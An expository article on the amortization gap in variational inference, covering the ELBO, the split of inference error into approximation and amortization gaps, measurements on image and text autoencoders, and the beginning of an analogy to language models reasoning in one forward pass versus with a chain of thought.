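# The amortization gap and what a neural network can conclude in a single pass

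## What is the amortization gap?

A neural network that maps every input directly to an inference result usually does somewhat worse than a procedure that works on each input separately. In variational inference, which turns hard probability calculations into optimization problems, this difference is called the amortization gap. Language models show what looks like a similar gap, since they do worse when they have to answer at once than when they write out their reasoning first. Is this the same phenomenon, and if so, which conclusions will a network miss in a single pass?

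### Hidden causes and why they are hard to infer

Variational inference starts from a model of something observed, $x$, and a latent variable, $z$, which is unobserved and helped to produce $x$. The model gives a probability $p(x,z)$ to every combination of the two, usually as the product of the prior $p(z)$, which is the probability of $z$ before seeing the data, and $p(x|z)$, the probability of observing $x$ given $z$. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, study models of this kind from drug development, in which $x$ is a series of measurements on one patient and $z$ holds that patient's individual parameters, such as how fast the body clears the drug.

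The quantity of interest is the posterior $p(z|x)$, the probability of each possible $z$ once $x$ is known. Bayes' rule gives it:

$$p(z|x) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x|z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \int p(z)\,p(x|z)\,dz.$$

In an invented trial with only two kinds of patient, one in ten clears the drug slowly. A blood test comes back high for 90% of the slow patients and 10% of the others. The overall probability of a high result is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Slow patients account for half of that, so a high result raises the probability that a patient is slow from 0.1 to 0.5.

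With two possible values of $z$, the denominator $p(x)$ is a sum of two terms. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) point out in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that such a sum is manageable as long as $z$ doesn't have too many possible values, but that the integral for a continuous $z$ is generally intractable, especially when a neural network computes $p(x|z)$. If $z$ has 50 dimensions, approximating the integral on a grid with ten points along each axis takes $10^{50}$ evaluations. Chen (2025) explains in *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* that drawing values of $z$ at random from the prior is hardly better, because the values that account well for a given $x$ tend to lie where samples from the prior rarely fall. Other methods sample from the posterior itself, but they become prohibitively slow in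 high dimensions.

The denominator is also the probability of the observed data under the model. People fit such models by adjusting them to make the logarithm of this probability large.

### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference gives up on the exact posterior. It fixes a family $\mathcal{Q}$ of simple distributions, often Gaussians with independent coordinates, and looks for the member $q(z)$ closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

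$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z|x)}\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over values of $z$ drawn from $q$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It equals minus the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $q$. Because the logarithm is concave, this average is at most the logarithm of the average of $p/q$. The average of $p/q$ under $q$ is at most 1, because the probabilities in $p$ add up to 1. So the average of $\log(p/q)$ is at most zero, and the KL divergence is at least zero.

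The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. Suppose someone ignores the high blood test and keeps the prior, 10% slow and 90% fast, as an approximation $q$ to the true posterior of 50% and 50%. The divergence from $q$ to the posterior is 0.37 nats, and in the opposite order it is 0.51 nats. Variational inference averages over $q$ because $q$ is easy to sample from and the posterior is not.

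This seems to leave the method stuck, because the formula for the divergence contains the unknown posterior. The way out takes a few lines of algebra, which Kim and colleagues set out in full. For every value of $z$, $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x)$. Take the logarithm, average both sides over $q$, and multiply and divide by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm. The result splits in two:

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}\right]}_{\mathcal{L}[q]} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

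The quantity $\mathcal{L}[q]$ is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Since the divergence is never negative, $\mathcal{L}[q]$ never exceeds $\log p(x)$, and the two are equal only when $q$ is the exact posterior. Because $\log p(x)$ doesn't depend on $q$, any change to $q$ that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. Computing the ELBO takes only $p(x,z)$ and $q(z)$, which are both available, so an optimizer can bring $q$ closer to the posterior without computing the posterior.

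We can check this with the blood test. The true value is $\log 0.18 = -1.715$. With the prior as $q$, the ELBO is −2.083. The difference is 0.368, which is the divergence we calculated earlier, to one more decimal place.

### Fitting each input, or learning a function

When there are many inputs $x$, the traditional approach repeats the whole search for each one, with a new $q$ that has its own mean and variance and is fitted by gradient ascent on the ELBO. We call this per-instance optimization. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) needed the resulting optima as a reference point in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. They started the mean and variance at the values of the prior and estimated the ELBO at each step from 100 samples of $z$. After every 100 steps, they compared the average of the last 100 ELBO values with the best average so far, and they stopped after ten comparisons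 in a row without improvement. Every input therefore took at least a thousand steps, and nothing learned on one input was reused for the next.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call algorithms of this sort memoryless because answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. They doubt that human perception works this way. Their example is a well-known blotchy picture of a dalmatian that most people can't make out at first. Once viewers have found the dalmatian, they recognize it instantly whenever they look again.

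The alternative is to learn the mapping from inputs to results. A neural network, the encoder or inference network, takes $x$ and outputs the mean and variance of a distribution $q(z|x)$. Training it takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each new input needs only one run of the network. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes amortized inference as computation done upfront so that later queries are fast. The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over many periods. The best-known system built this way is the variational autoencoder, which trains an encoder jointly with a decoder, the network that computes $p(x|z)$. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) contrasts "a single forward pass" with a full optimization process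 for each sample.

Besides being faster, an encoder uses one set of parameters, usually written $\phi$, however large the dataset grows, while per-instance optimization needs a separate set for every data point. The encoder can also handle inputs that were not in the training data.

The price comes from the training objective. Training adjusts $\phi$ to maximize the sum of the ELBOs over all the training inputs:

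$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big[q_\phi(z|x_i)\big].$$

Because every input shares the same $\phi$, an adjustment that improves the result for one input can worsen it for another. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) traces the amortization gap to this sharing and describes the gap as the encoder's inability to reach the optimum for each instance. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) also traces the gap to sharing, and proposes a second network that modifies the encoder's parameters for each input while keeping inference to one pass. The objective is also a plain sum over the data, so an input that appears a thousand times has a thousand times as much influence on $\phi$ as one that appears once.

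### Splitting the error in two

An encoder's result can fall short of the true posterior because the posterior has a shape that no member of $\mathcal{Q}$ can match, or because the encoder didn't pick the best member. Cremer and colleagues separate these. For a given input, let $q$ be the distribution that the encoder outputs and let $q^*$ be the member of $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest ELBO, the one that perfect per-instance optimization would find. The total error, which they call the inference gap, is $\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q]$. Subtract $\mathcal{L}[q^*]$ and add it back:

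$$\underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{inference gap}} = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

Neither part can be negative. The approximation gap equals $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p(z|x))$, by the identity for the ELBO, and a KL divergence is never negative. The amortization gap is the highest ELBO in the family minus the ELBO of a member of the same family, so it can't be negative either. This second argument assumes that $q^*$ is the true maximum. In an experiment, $q^*$ is whatever the optimizer found, and if the optimizer stopped early or got stuck, the measured amortization gap will be too small and could even be negative.

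Written with divergences, the amortization gap is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(z|x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q^*\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

So the amortization gap is a difference between two divergences from the posterior, which need not equal the divergence between $q$ and $q^*$. It measures how much worse the encoder's output $q$ approximates the posterior than $q^*$ does. The gap can be small even when $q$ is quite unlike $q^*$, if the ELBO is flat in the direction that separates them.

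Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, reach the same ordering by comparing the sets of distributions available to each method. Someone choosing distributions one at a time could pick any collection that an encoder produces for a dataset. They could also pick different distributions for two identical inputs, which an encoder can't do because a function must return the same result for both. Amortized inference therefore searches a strictly smaller set and can't do better.

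It can do equally well, though, if some function sends every input to its own optimum and the encoder is flexible enough to represent that function. Margossian and Blei call this an ideal inference function. They prove that one exists when each observation depends only on its own latent variable and on parameters common to the whole dataset, as in the ordinary variational autoencoder. In some other models no such function exists. In a hidden Markov model, for example, the latent variables form a chain in which each depends on the one before, and two identical observations at different points of the chain can have different optima. The gap remains in these models however large the encoder is.

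A similar loss occurs when designers withhold some of the relevant information from the encoder. Bayer and colleagues examine sequence models in which the posterior depends on the entire sequence but the encoder receives only the past. The encoder must then produce the same output for all sequences with the same past, so that output is a compromise among posteriors that may be very different. They call this loss the conditioning gap and treat it as a third source of error, because neither a richer family nor a bigger encoder removes it.

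Cremer and colleagues define the amortization gap to include both the loss that remains with the best encoder of the given kind and the extra loss when training doesn't find that encoder. Rohleff and Schropp use the term only for the first and call the second the optimization gap.

### An example with three inputs

A toy case small enough to solve by hand shows where the error occurs. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and their true posteriors are Gaussians with variance 1 and means 1, 2 and 6 respectively. The family $\mathcal{Q}$ contains all Gaussians with variance 1, so per-instance optimization finds each posterior exactly and the approximation gap is zero. The encoder, however, can only multiply its input $x$ by a single adjustable number $a$, so it outputs the mean $f(x) = ax$.

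The KL divergence between two Gaussians has a closed form, and when both have variance 1 everything in it cancels except half the squared distance between the means. The amortization gap for an input with optimal mean $m$ is therefore

$$\frac{(ax - m)^2}{2}.$$

Training picks the $a$ with the smallest average gap. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = \sum w\,x\,m \,/ \sum w\,x^2$, where $w$ is the frequency of each input.

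If inputs 1 and 2 each make up 49% of the data and input 3 makes up the remaining 2%, then $a = 2.81/2.63$, or about 1.07. If the three inputs are equally common, $a = 23/14$, or about 1.64.

| Input | Optimal mean | Output at 49%, 49%, 2% | Gap (nats) | Output at equal frequencies | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.002 | 1.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.14 | 0.009 | 3.29 | 0.83 |
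| 3 | 6 | 3.21 | 3.9 | 4.93 | 0.57 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.08 | | 0.54 |

An encoder can have a small average gap and still make a very large error on a rare input. The encoder trained on the lopsided data loses an average of 0.08 nats per input, compared with 0.54 for the one trained on equal frequencies. But about 93% of that 0.08 comes from input 3, which makes up 2% of the data. The loss on input 3 is 3.9 nats, so the lower bound on $p(x)$ is about fifty times smaller than $p(x)$ itself. Someone who looked only at the average, or tested on a few dozen typical inputs, could easily miss this error.

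Input 3's posterior has the same simple shape as the others, and an optimizer working on it alone would easily find the mean of 6. The error on input 3 is large because the encoder has only one adjustable number. The frequent inputs are fit best when that number is near 1, and the rare input has too little weight to change it much. Different frequencies can move the worst error to input 2, even with the same posteriors and the same form of encoder. A more flexible encoder can remove the conflict. For example, $f(x) = 1.5x^2 - 3.5x + 3$ passes through all three optima, so it is an ideal inference function for this dataset.

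The toy case also shows that the average may reveal little about imperfect training. If training stops at $a = 1$, the encoder is exactly right on inputs 1 and 2, but its loss on input 3 rises to 4.5 nats. The average rises by only about 0.006.

Psychologists have proposed that human judgment has the same weakness. In *A theory of learning to infer* (2020), Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues suggest that the brain has a recognition model that maps queries to probability distributions, tuned so that its outputs are as close as possible to the true posterior on average. With limited resources, they argue, such a model will be more accurate for probable queries than for improbable ones. They use this to explain why people sometimes give too little weight to prior probabilities and sometimes too little to the evidence. In their experiment, they shifted people between the two errors by changing which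 queries came up. This is indirect evidence that the brain has a recognition model, but the change in errors is what we would expect from the three-input case.

### Forward passes and written reasoning

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the usual design, one forward pass runs the sequence through a fixed stack of layers and produces one new token. The system then appends that token to the sequence and runs the stack again. A direct answer has no reasoning tokens before it, so a one-token answer takes a single pass and a longer one takes several. In extended reasoning, the model generates intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before its answer.

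Intermediate tokens extend the computation as well as display it. The layers limit how many computation steps can follow one another within one pass, but a token written in one pass is input to all the later ones, so results can build on earlier results for as long as the text continues. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses this to define how much sequential computation a network can do between one readable token and the next. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a long enough chain of serial steps in a transformer has to pass through the chain of thought.

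## What makes the gap large or small in variational autoencoders?

A researcher can measure a variational autoencoder's amortization gap on an image by computing the ELBO with the encoder's output, optimizing the approximate posterior for that image alone, and subtracting the first ELBO from the optimized one. In published measurements on small images, the gap ranges from less than one nat to more than forty.

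### Measurements on images

Cremer and colleagues trained autoencoders on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They rounded every pixel value to 0 or 1, which leaves three bits per pixel in the color images, one for each channel. The latent variable had 50 dimensions, and the encoder for the first two datasets had two hidden layers of 200 units. Because optimizing each image separately is slow, they measured the gaps on 1,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10.

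The approximation gap also requires $\log p(x)$, which can't be computed exactly for such a model. Cremer and colleagues estimated it with two methods that both give lower bounds, and kept the higher value. The importance-weighted bound draws 5,000 values of $z$ from the approximating distribution, averages the ratio $p(x,z)/q(z|x)$ over them and takes the logarithm. It approaches $\log p(x)$ as the number of draws grows. Annealed importance sampling starts 100 chains of samples at the prior, moves them toward the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions, and computes the bound from weights accumulated along the way. It doesn't use the encoder. On data simulated from the model, an upper bound is also available, and the upper and lower bounds agreed to within 0.1 nats for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and within 1 nat for CIFAR. An error in this estimate would change only the approximation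 gap, because $\log p(x)$ doesn't appear in the amortization gap.

Each model was trained with one of two families of distributions. One contains the Gaussians with independent coordinates. The other uses a normalizing flow, which passes a sample from a Gaussian through a series of learned, invertible transformations, so the resulting distribution can bend or have several peaks.

| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) | Amortization share |
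|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 48% |
| MNIST | Flow | 1.44 | 1.41 | 49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 58% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flow | 1.69 | 4.66 | 73% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 72% |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Flow | 1.60 | 42.12 | 96% |

With Gaussians, the two gaps are about equal on MNIST, while on CIFAR the amortization gap is two and a half times as large as the approximation gap. A CIFAR image has about four times as many binary values as an MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image (3,072 against 784). This explains only some of the increase in the amortization gap, because the gap per binary value also rises, from about 0.002 nats on MNIST to 0.005 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.012 on CIFAR. The CIFAR model also had a different architecture, a convolutional one, so the data may not be the only reason.

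On CIFAR, the flow nearly eliminated the approximation gap, but the amortization gap rose from 37 to 42 nats, so the total error fell only from 52 to 44. On MNIST, the flow didn't reduce the approximation gap, which is surprising because flows are chosen for their flexibility.

### How the decoder adapts

This happens because the posterior isn't fixed. Training adjusts the decoder and encoder together to raise the ELBO, which equals $\log p(x)$ minus the divergence between $q$ and the posterior. Changes to the decoder can therefore raise the ELBO either by making the data more probable or by giving the posteriors a shape that the variational family can match.

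Cremer and colleagues tested this by fitting the best possible Gaussian to the posteriors of decoders that had been trained with different families. On MNIST, the best Gaussian fell 1.4 nats short for the decoder trained with Gaussians and 24.6 nats short for the one trained with flows. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell 3.1 and 35 nats short. So training with Gaussians had made the decoders' posteriors nearly Gaussian. Larger decoders' posteriors came closer to Gaussian, with the approximation gap on MNIST falling from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four.

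This adaptation shrinks the approximation gap much more than the amortization gap. Even if every posterior is exactly Gaussian, its mean and variance can depend on the image in a complicated way, and the encoder still has to predict them. The amortization gaps in the table are similar for the two families. Cremer and colleagues give the decoder's adaptation as one reason amortization is often the larger source of error.

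The gap can be small because the decoder has adapted to produce easy posteriors, rather than because the encoder is good, and such a decoder may be a worse model of the data. *The Diffusion Encoder* illustrates this with a toy problem in which a Gaussian encoder pushes the decoder toward a mostly linear function of $z$. Cremer and colleagues normally began training with no weight on the entropy of $q$, the term that rewards spread-out distributions, and raised the weight gradually. When they skipped this warm-up on Fashion-MNIST, the amortization gap of the Gaussian model fell from 4.22 to 3.05 nats and the approximation gap from 3.06 to 1.29. But the estimated $\log p(x)$ also fell, from −97.5 to −102.6, so the model described the images worse.

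### The size of the encoder

Isolating the encoder's contribution requires holding the posteriors fixed, so Cremer and colleagues trained an autoencoder on MNIST, discarded its encoder, froze the decoder and trained new encoders for it. These encoders had no hidden layers, so they could compute only linear functions of the image. With a Gaussian family, the approximation gap was only 1.91 nats, which means good Gaussian approximations existed for these images, but the amortization gap was 43.22 nats because the linear encoders couldn't produce them.

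When Cremer and colleagues gave the linear encoder a flow instead of a Gaussian, the amortization gap fell to about 13 nats. The approximation gap, which flows are supposed to reduce, fell by only about 1.5 nats. The transformations in a flow are neural networks, and their parameters add capacity to the mapping from images to distributions. Cremer and colleagues point out that earlier work may have credited richer families of distributions with improvements that came from better amortization.

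Enlarging an encoder that is already decent also reduces the gap, but by much less. With 500 units per hidden layer instead of 200, the amortization gap of the Gaussian model fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. These runs also retrained the decoder, so the comparison is less clean than the one with the frozen decoder. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* reports a smaller gap on both synthetic and real images when the encoder's parameters can vary with the input.

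Very simple encoders are common outside variational autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes a neural network's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder's encoder is usually a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so it may miss a better sparse description of an activation.

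### New inputs

All these figures come from training images, but an encoder can overfit, learning outputs that suit those images but not new ones. Cremer and colleagues tracked both gaps during training on Fashion-MNIST, using training and held-out images. The approximation gap was about the same for both sets of images, so the held-out posteriors were no harder to approximate. However, the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model they tried. A model with a larger encoder and one with a flow reached similar values of $\log p(x)$ on held-out images, but the model with the larger encoder had a clearly lower ELBO on them. Per-instance optimization doesn't have this problem, because it fits each new image from scratch.

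Shu, Bui and colleagues measured the damage on MNIST test images in *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018). Their standard model had an inference gap of 8.54 nats, and a larger encoder raised it to 11.32. They didn't split this gap into its parts. The larger encoder also lowered the test log-likelihood by half a nat, so it harmed the decoder as well, an effect Cremer and colleagues had not seen.

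Shu and colleagues therefore made encoders less flexible on purpose. In one method, they added random noise to the images before encoding them. A noisy image could have come from any of several training images, so the best output is a compromise among their posteriors. They prove that, for an encoder of unlimited capacity, training images closer to the noisy image have more influence on the compromise. Adding noise therefore forces similar images to have similar outputs. In the limit of very strong noise, every image gets the same output.

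With moderate noise, the test gap fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.9 to 23.4 on a set of object silhouettes. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it rose slightly, from 12.0 to 12.6, though the test log-likelihood improved on all three datasets. The model generally overfitted with too little noise and underfitted with too much.

Their explanation of why a restricted encoder can help the decoder also qualifies the point about adaptation. They rewrite the training objective as the log-likelihood minus the smallest average divergence that any encoder of the chosen kind can achieve. This objective penalizes a decoder whose posteriors such an encoder can't predict, even if each posterior is perfectly Gaussian, so the decoder is under some pressure to reduce the amortization gap too. On small datasets this can help, because it discourages the decoder from fitting peculiarities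 of the training images.

### Rare features

Images may be a favorable case for amortization. Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017), in *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, suggest this is because pixels carry a lot of redundant information. They studied documents, represented by how often each word occurs, using about 789,000 news articles with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1.1 million Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of 20,000. Most words are absent from most documents, and many are rare across the whole collection.

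They compared the encoder's output with the result of 100 further steps of gradient ascent on the same document. They measured both in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model would be choosing among at each position, so lower is better. For a decoder with three layers, the bound on test perplexity for the news articles was 396 with the encoder's output and 355 after optimization. The difference is about 0.11 nats per word, or 11 nats for a 100-word article.

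The encoder did worst on documents with many rare words, which Krishnan and colleagues defined as words that occur in fewer than 5% of training documents. For 20,000 documents, they computed the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the optimized distribution. This divergence isn't the amortization gap itself, but its rank correlation with the number of rare words was about 0.88 on the training data. Some of that correlation may come from long documents, since they didn't adjust the counts for length. But another experiment supports the same conclusion for whole datasets. When they restricted Wikipedia to its most frequent words and then gradually added rarer ones, the benefit of optimizing during training grew.

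This resembles the example with three inputs, except that the rarity is now in a feature that many inputs may contain. Neither extra capacity nor longer training fixed the problem. A deeper encoder made the learned model slightly worse, which Krishnan and colleagues attribute to slower learning when noisy gradients have to pass through more layers. On Wikipedia, a model trained with the encoder alone was still worse after more than 150 passes through the data than one trained with optimized results was after ten. Giving rare words more weight in the encoder's input helped a little, lowering the perplexity with the encoder's output from 396 to 384.

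The encoder's errors also harm the decoder. Early in training the encoder is poor, so the decoder learns from a very loose bound and can settle into a bad solution. On Wikipedia, the three-layer decoder used only about ten of its 100 latent dimensions, but it used more when it learned from optimized results instead. Rohleff and Schropp analyze this damage mathematically for their models of drug data and find that a persistent shortfall in the encoder contributes an error to the final fit on the order of the shortfall's square root, so cutting the shortfall by a factor of 100 cuts this error only by a factor of ten.

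### When can an encoder match per-instance optimization?

An encoder can be free of the gap only if the model has an ideal inference function. Margossian and Blei treat finding this function as a problem of interpolation. Let $\nu_n^*$ be the parameters, such as the mean and variance, of the optimal distribution for the latent variable $z_n$ that belongs to the observation $x_n$. An encoder $f$ closes the gap on a dataset if

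$$f(x_n) = \nu_n^* \quad \text{for every } n.$$

They call this the amortization interpolation problem. An encoder can solve it when equal observations have equal optimal parameters and the encoder's class of functions contains a solution. The first condition depends on the probability model, and the second depends on the network.

Their theorem says that the ordinary variational autoencoder and other models with its structure meet the first condition. They call these simple hierarchical models. With $\theta$ for the parameters common to the whole dataset, the structure is

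$$p(\theta, z, x) = p(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(z_n|\theta)\,p(x_n|z_n,\theta).$$

The proof starts from a standard fact about approximations that treat the variables as independent. At the optimum, the distribution of each $z_n$ is proportional to the exponential of the average of $\log p(\theta,z,x)$, where the average is over $\theta$ and all the other latent variables. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, and only two of its terms contain $z_n$. The rest are constants that disappear when we normalize the distribution, which leaves

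$$q(z_n) \propto \exp\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(z_n|\theta) + \log p(x_n|z_n,\theta)\big]\Big\}.$$

The other observations affect this expression only through $q(\theta)$, which is the same for every $n$. Only $x_n$ is specific to $z_n$, so equal observations have equal optima and an ideal inference function exists.

The simplest example is linear. Suppose that each $z_n$ has a standard Gaussian prior, and that $x_n$ is Gaussian with mean $\theta + \tau z_n$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are known and $\theta$ is not. Margossian and Blei show that the optimal variance is then the same for every observation and that the optimal mean is

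$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(x_n - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the dataset. With $\tau = \sigma = 1$ and $\bar{x} = 4$, for instance, an observation of 6 has an optimal mean of 1. The value $\bar{x}$ depends on all the data, but an encoder doesn't need to receive it as an input, because it is a constant that training can absorb into the intercept. Three parameters are enough: a slope, an intercept and a variance. Per-instance optimization of 10,000 observations needs 20,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each. In a simulation of that size, the linear encoder reached the same ELBO in about a tenth of the time.

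The theorem also has a converse. If an observation $x_i$ depends directly on the latent variable $z_n$ of a different observation, then $x_i$ appears in the formula for $q(z_n)$, and it generally doesn't appear in the same way in the formulas for the other latent variables. The same happens if $z_n$ depends on another latent variable $z_i$, since the distribution of $z_i$ depends on $x_i$. Removing both kinds of dependence leaves exactly the simple hierarchical model. Other models can satisfy the theorem's conclusion by chance, for example if they are so symmetric that all latent variables have the same optimum, so the theorem covers dependence structures and not every individual distribution.

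The hidden Markov model fails because its latent variables are connected. In the sequence high, high, high, low, the second and third observations are the same, but the third is next to a low one, which may lower the inferred value of its latent variable. Giving the encoder the neighbors as well doesn't solve the problem in general, since two places in a long sequence can have identical neighbors and differ further away. Every observation influences every latent variable by an amount that depends on the distance between them, so the encoder can't absorb the influence of the rest of the data as a constant.

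In some time series, giving the encoder a wider input closes the amortization gap. Margossian and Blei construct an example in which each latent variable depends on the previous observation but not on the previous latent variable. An encoder that received both $x_{n-1}$ and $x_n$ reached the optimum with four units in each hidden layer, while one that received only $x_n$ fell short even with 20.

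Margossian and Blei have no theorem for the second condition, so they tested it by experiment. For a nonlinear model with 10,000 observations, hidden layers of four units were enough to match per-instance optimization. With some random starting points, though, training still hadn't converged after 20,000 steps, so training can fail to find a solution that the function class contains. On 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, an encoder with hidden layers of 64 units or more reached the same ELBO as per-instance optimization. Cremer and colleagues found a gap of 4 nats on the same dataset with a wider encoder, but they measured it differently. They took a finished model and optimized the variational parameters for each image until the ELBO stopped improving. Margossian and Blei learned the generative model at the same time and can't guarantee that either method converged, so both may have stopped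 short of the optimum. The two studies also used different generative models.

A network that has to cover more cases also needs more training. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained networks to infer the parameters of psychological models of decision-making. They allowed 32 million simulations to be shared among five networks that each handled one version of a model, and the same number for a single network that handled a whole family of versions. For the best-known model, the median normalized error was 0.078 with the separate networks and 0.087 with the single one. A network that covered three families had an error of 0.091. These comparisons are with more specialized networks rather than the optimum for each instance, so they measure the error added by covering more cases, not the full amortization gap. More simulations reduced this added error.

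### When the encoder discards information

An encoder can receive all the relevant data and still lose some of it before producing its output. Young (2026) analyzes an example in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Given $n$ measurements of a function, it yields an exact prediction, with its uncertainty, for the value at any other point, but the computation grows with the cube of $n$. A neural process approximates this prediction with one pass through a network. It turns each measurement into a feature vector, averages the vectors, and computes the distribution of a latent variable from the average.

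The exact posterior depends on the squares and products of the features, which their average doesn't determine. Young gives an example with a single feature, $\sqrt{2}\cos(\pi x)$, where $x$ is the measurement's position on a line from 0 to 1. The feature averages to zero over measurements at 0.10 and 0.90, and also over measurements at 0.45 and 0.55. But the first pair is much more informative, with a posterior variance of 0.30 compared with 0.94 for the second. Since the average is the same, the network has to output the same variance for both pairs, no matter how large its later layers are.

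This part of the error shrinks as the number of measurements grows. If the measurements fall at random places, the average of the squared feature gets close to its expected value, which the network can use for every dataset. The remaining deviation has a variance proportional to $1/n$, and for small deviations the KL divergence is proportional to the deviation squared. With one feature, Young finds the resulting gap approaches $1/(8n)$ nats.

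A better aggregation rule removes most of the gap. The network can average the squares and pairwise products of the features instead of the features themselves. With three features, this gives six averages instead of three, matching the six distinct entries in the posterior's covariance matrix. The gap then shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$. In Young's simulations with three features, the new rule lowered the gap from 0.0082 to 0.0016 nats with 50 measurements, and from 0.0014 to 0.00003 nats with 500.

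Young separates this gap from another error that more data doesn't remove. In a Gaussian process with known settings, the uncertainty of a prediction depends on where the measurements are, not on their values. The neural process computes its uncertainty from a summary that mixes locations and values, so the uncertainty changes when only the values change. In a trained network, most of this unwanted variation remained when the number of measurements rose from 5 to 1,000. Young recommends computing the uncertainty from the locations alone, but only when the process is known. If the network must also infer the kind of function, the values help it do so. The mathematical results assume a simplified network, but the trained network behaved in the same general way despite breaking some of the assumptions.

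### Causes of the gap

The gap has four main causes, and they call for different remedies:

- The function class is too weak to contain a good solution, as with the linear encoder on MNIST. A larger encoder helps.
- Training doesn't find the best function in the class, for instance because important features are rare or the starting point was unlucky. More or better training may help, while a larger encoder may not.
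- The function fits the training inputs but generalizes poorly to new ones. More data or a smoother encoder helps, and a larger encoder can make things worse.
- The encoder doesn't receive some of the information that the optimum depends on, or discards it along the way. Neither size nor training can make up for this, and the encoder needs a wider input or a better summary.

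## How can the gap be defined for a language model?

A variational autoencoder has a probability model that determines a posterior, a family of distributions to approximate it with, and an ELBO that scores every member of the family. To define an amortization gap for a language model, we have to find counterparts for all three. Most people who have made the comparison use amortization as a loose analogy and haven't tried to find them.

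### The analogy so far

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimizer. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation as it comes up, the way a chess program searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from situations to solutions, then only applies it. Millidge counts almost all of modern machine learning as amortized, because a trained network computes its output in a forward pass. He makes an exception for chain-of-thought prompting, which a footnote describes as eliciting "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability" from the language model.

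Some researchers informally call reasoning at inference time "un-amortization", since the model repeats for every question computation that training could have done in advance. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, uses similar language about small models that answer questions about images. DatologyAI's largest model averaged 69.1% accuracy with about 30 tokens per answer, while a reasoning model of the same size averaged 70.4% with 1,284. The paper calls a short correct answer amortized inference, because the compute-intensive deliberation happened during training. But it adds in a footnote that the analogy concerns the direction of the work, not the formalism.

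The version closest to the original comes from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), which proposes a design for autonomous agents. To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the results with a world model, scores them with a cost module, and revises the sequence until the predicted cost is low. It can also act without planning, using a policy module that produces an action in one pass. LeCun suggests training this module to imitate the actions that planning finds, and describes the trained module as performing a form of amortized inference.

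In this design, the fast policy's gap is the predicted cost of its actions minus the lowest predicted cost of any action sequence. The gap can't be negative, because both terms use the same cost module and the second is a minimum. An ordinary language model has no separate world model or cost module, so its gap can't be defined this way.

### The chain of thought as a latent variable

A more exact approach treats the chain of thought as a latent variable. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ a chain and $y$ an answer. The probability that the model reaches $y$ by reasoning is a sum over all the chains it might write:

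$$p(y|x) = \sum_z p(z|x)\,p(y|x,z).$$
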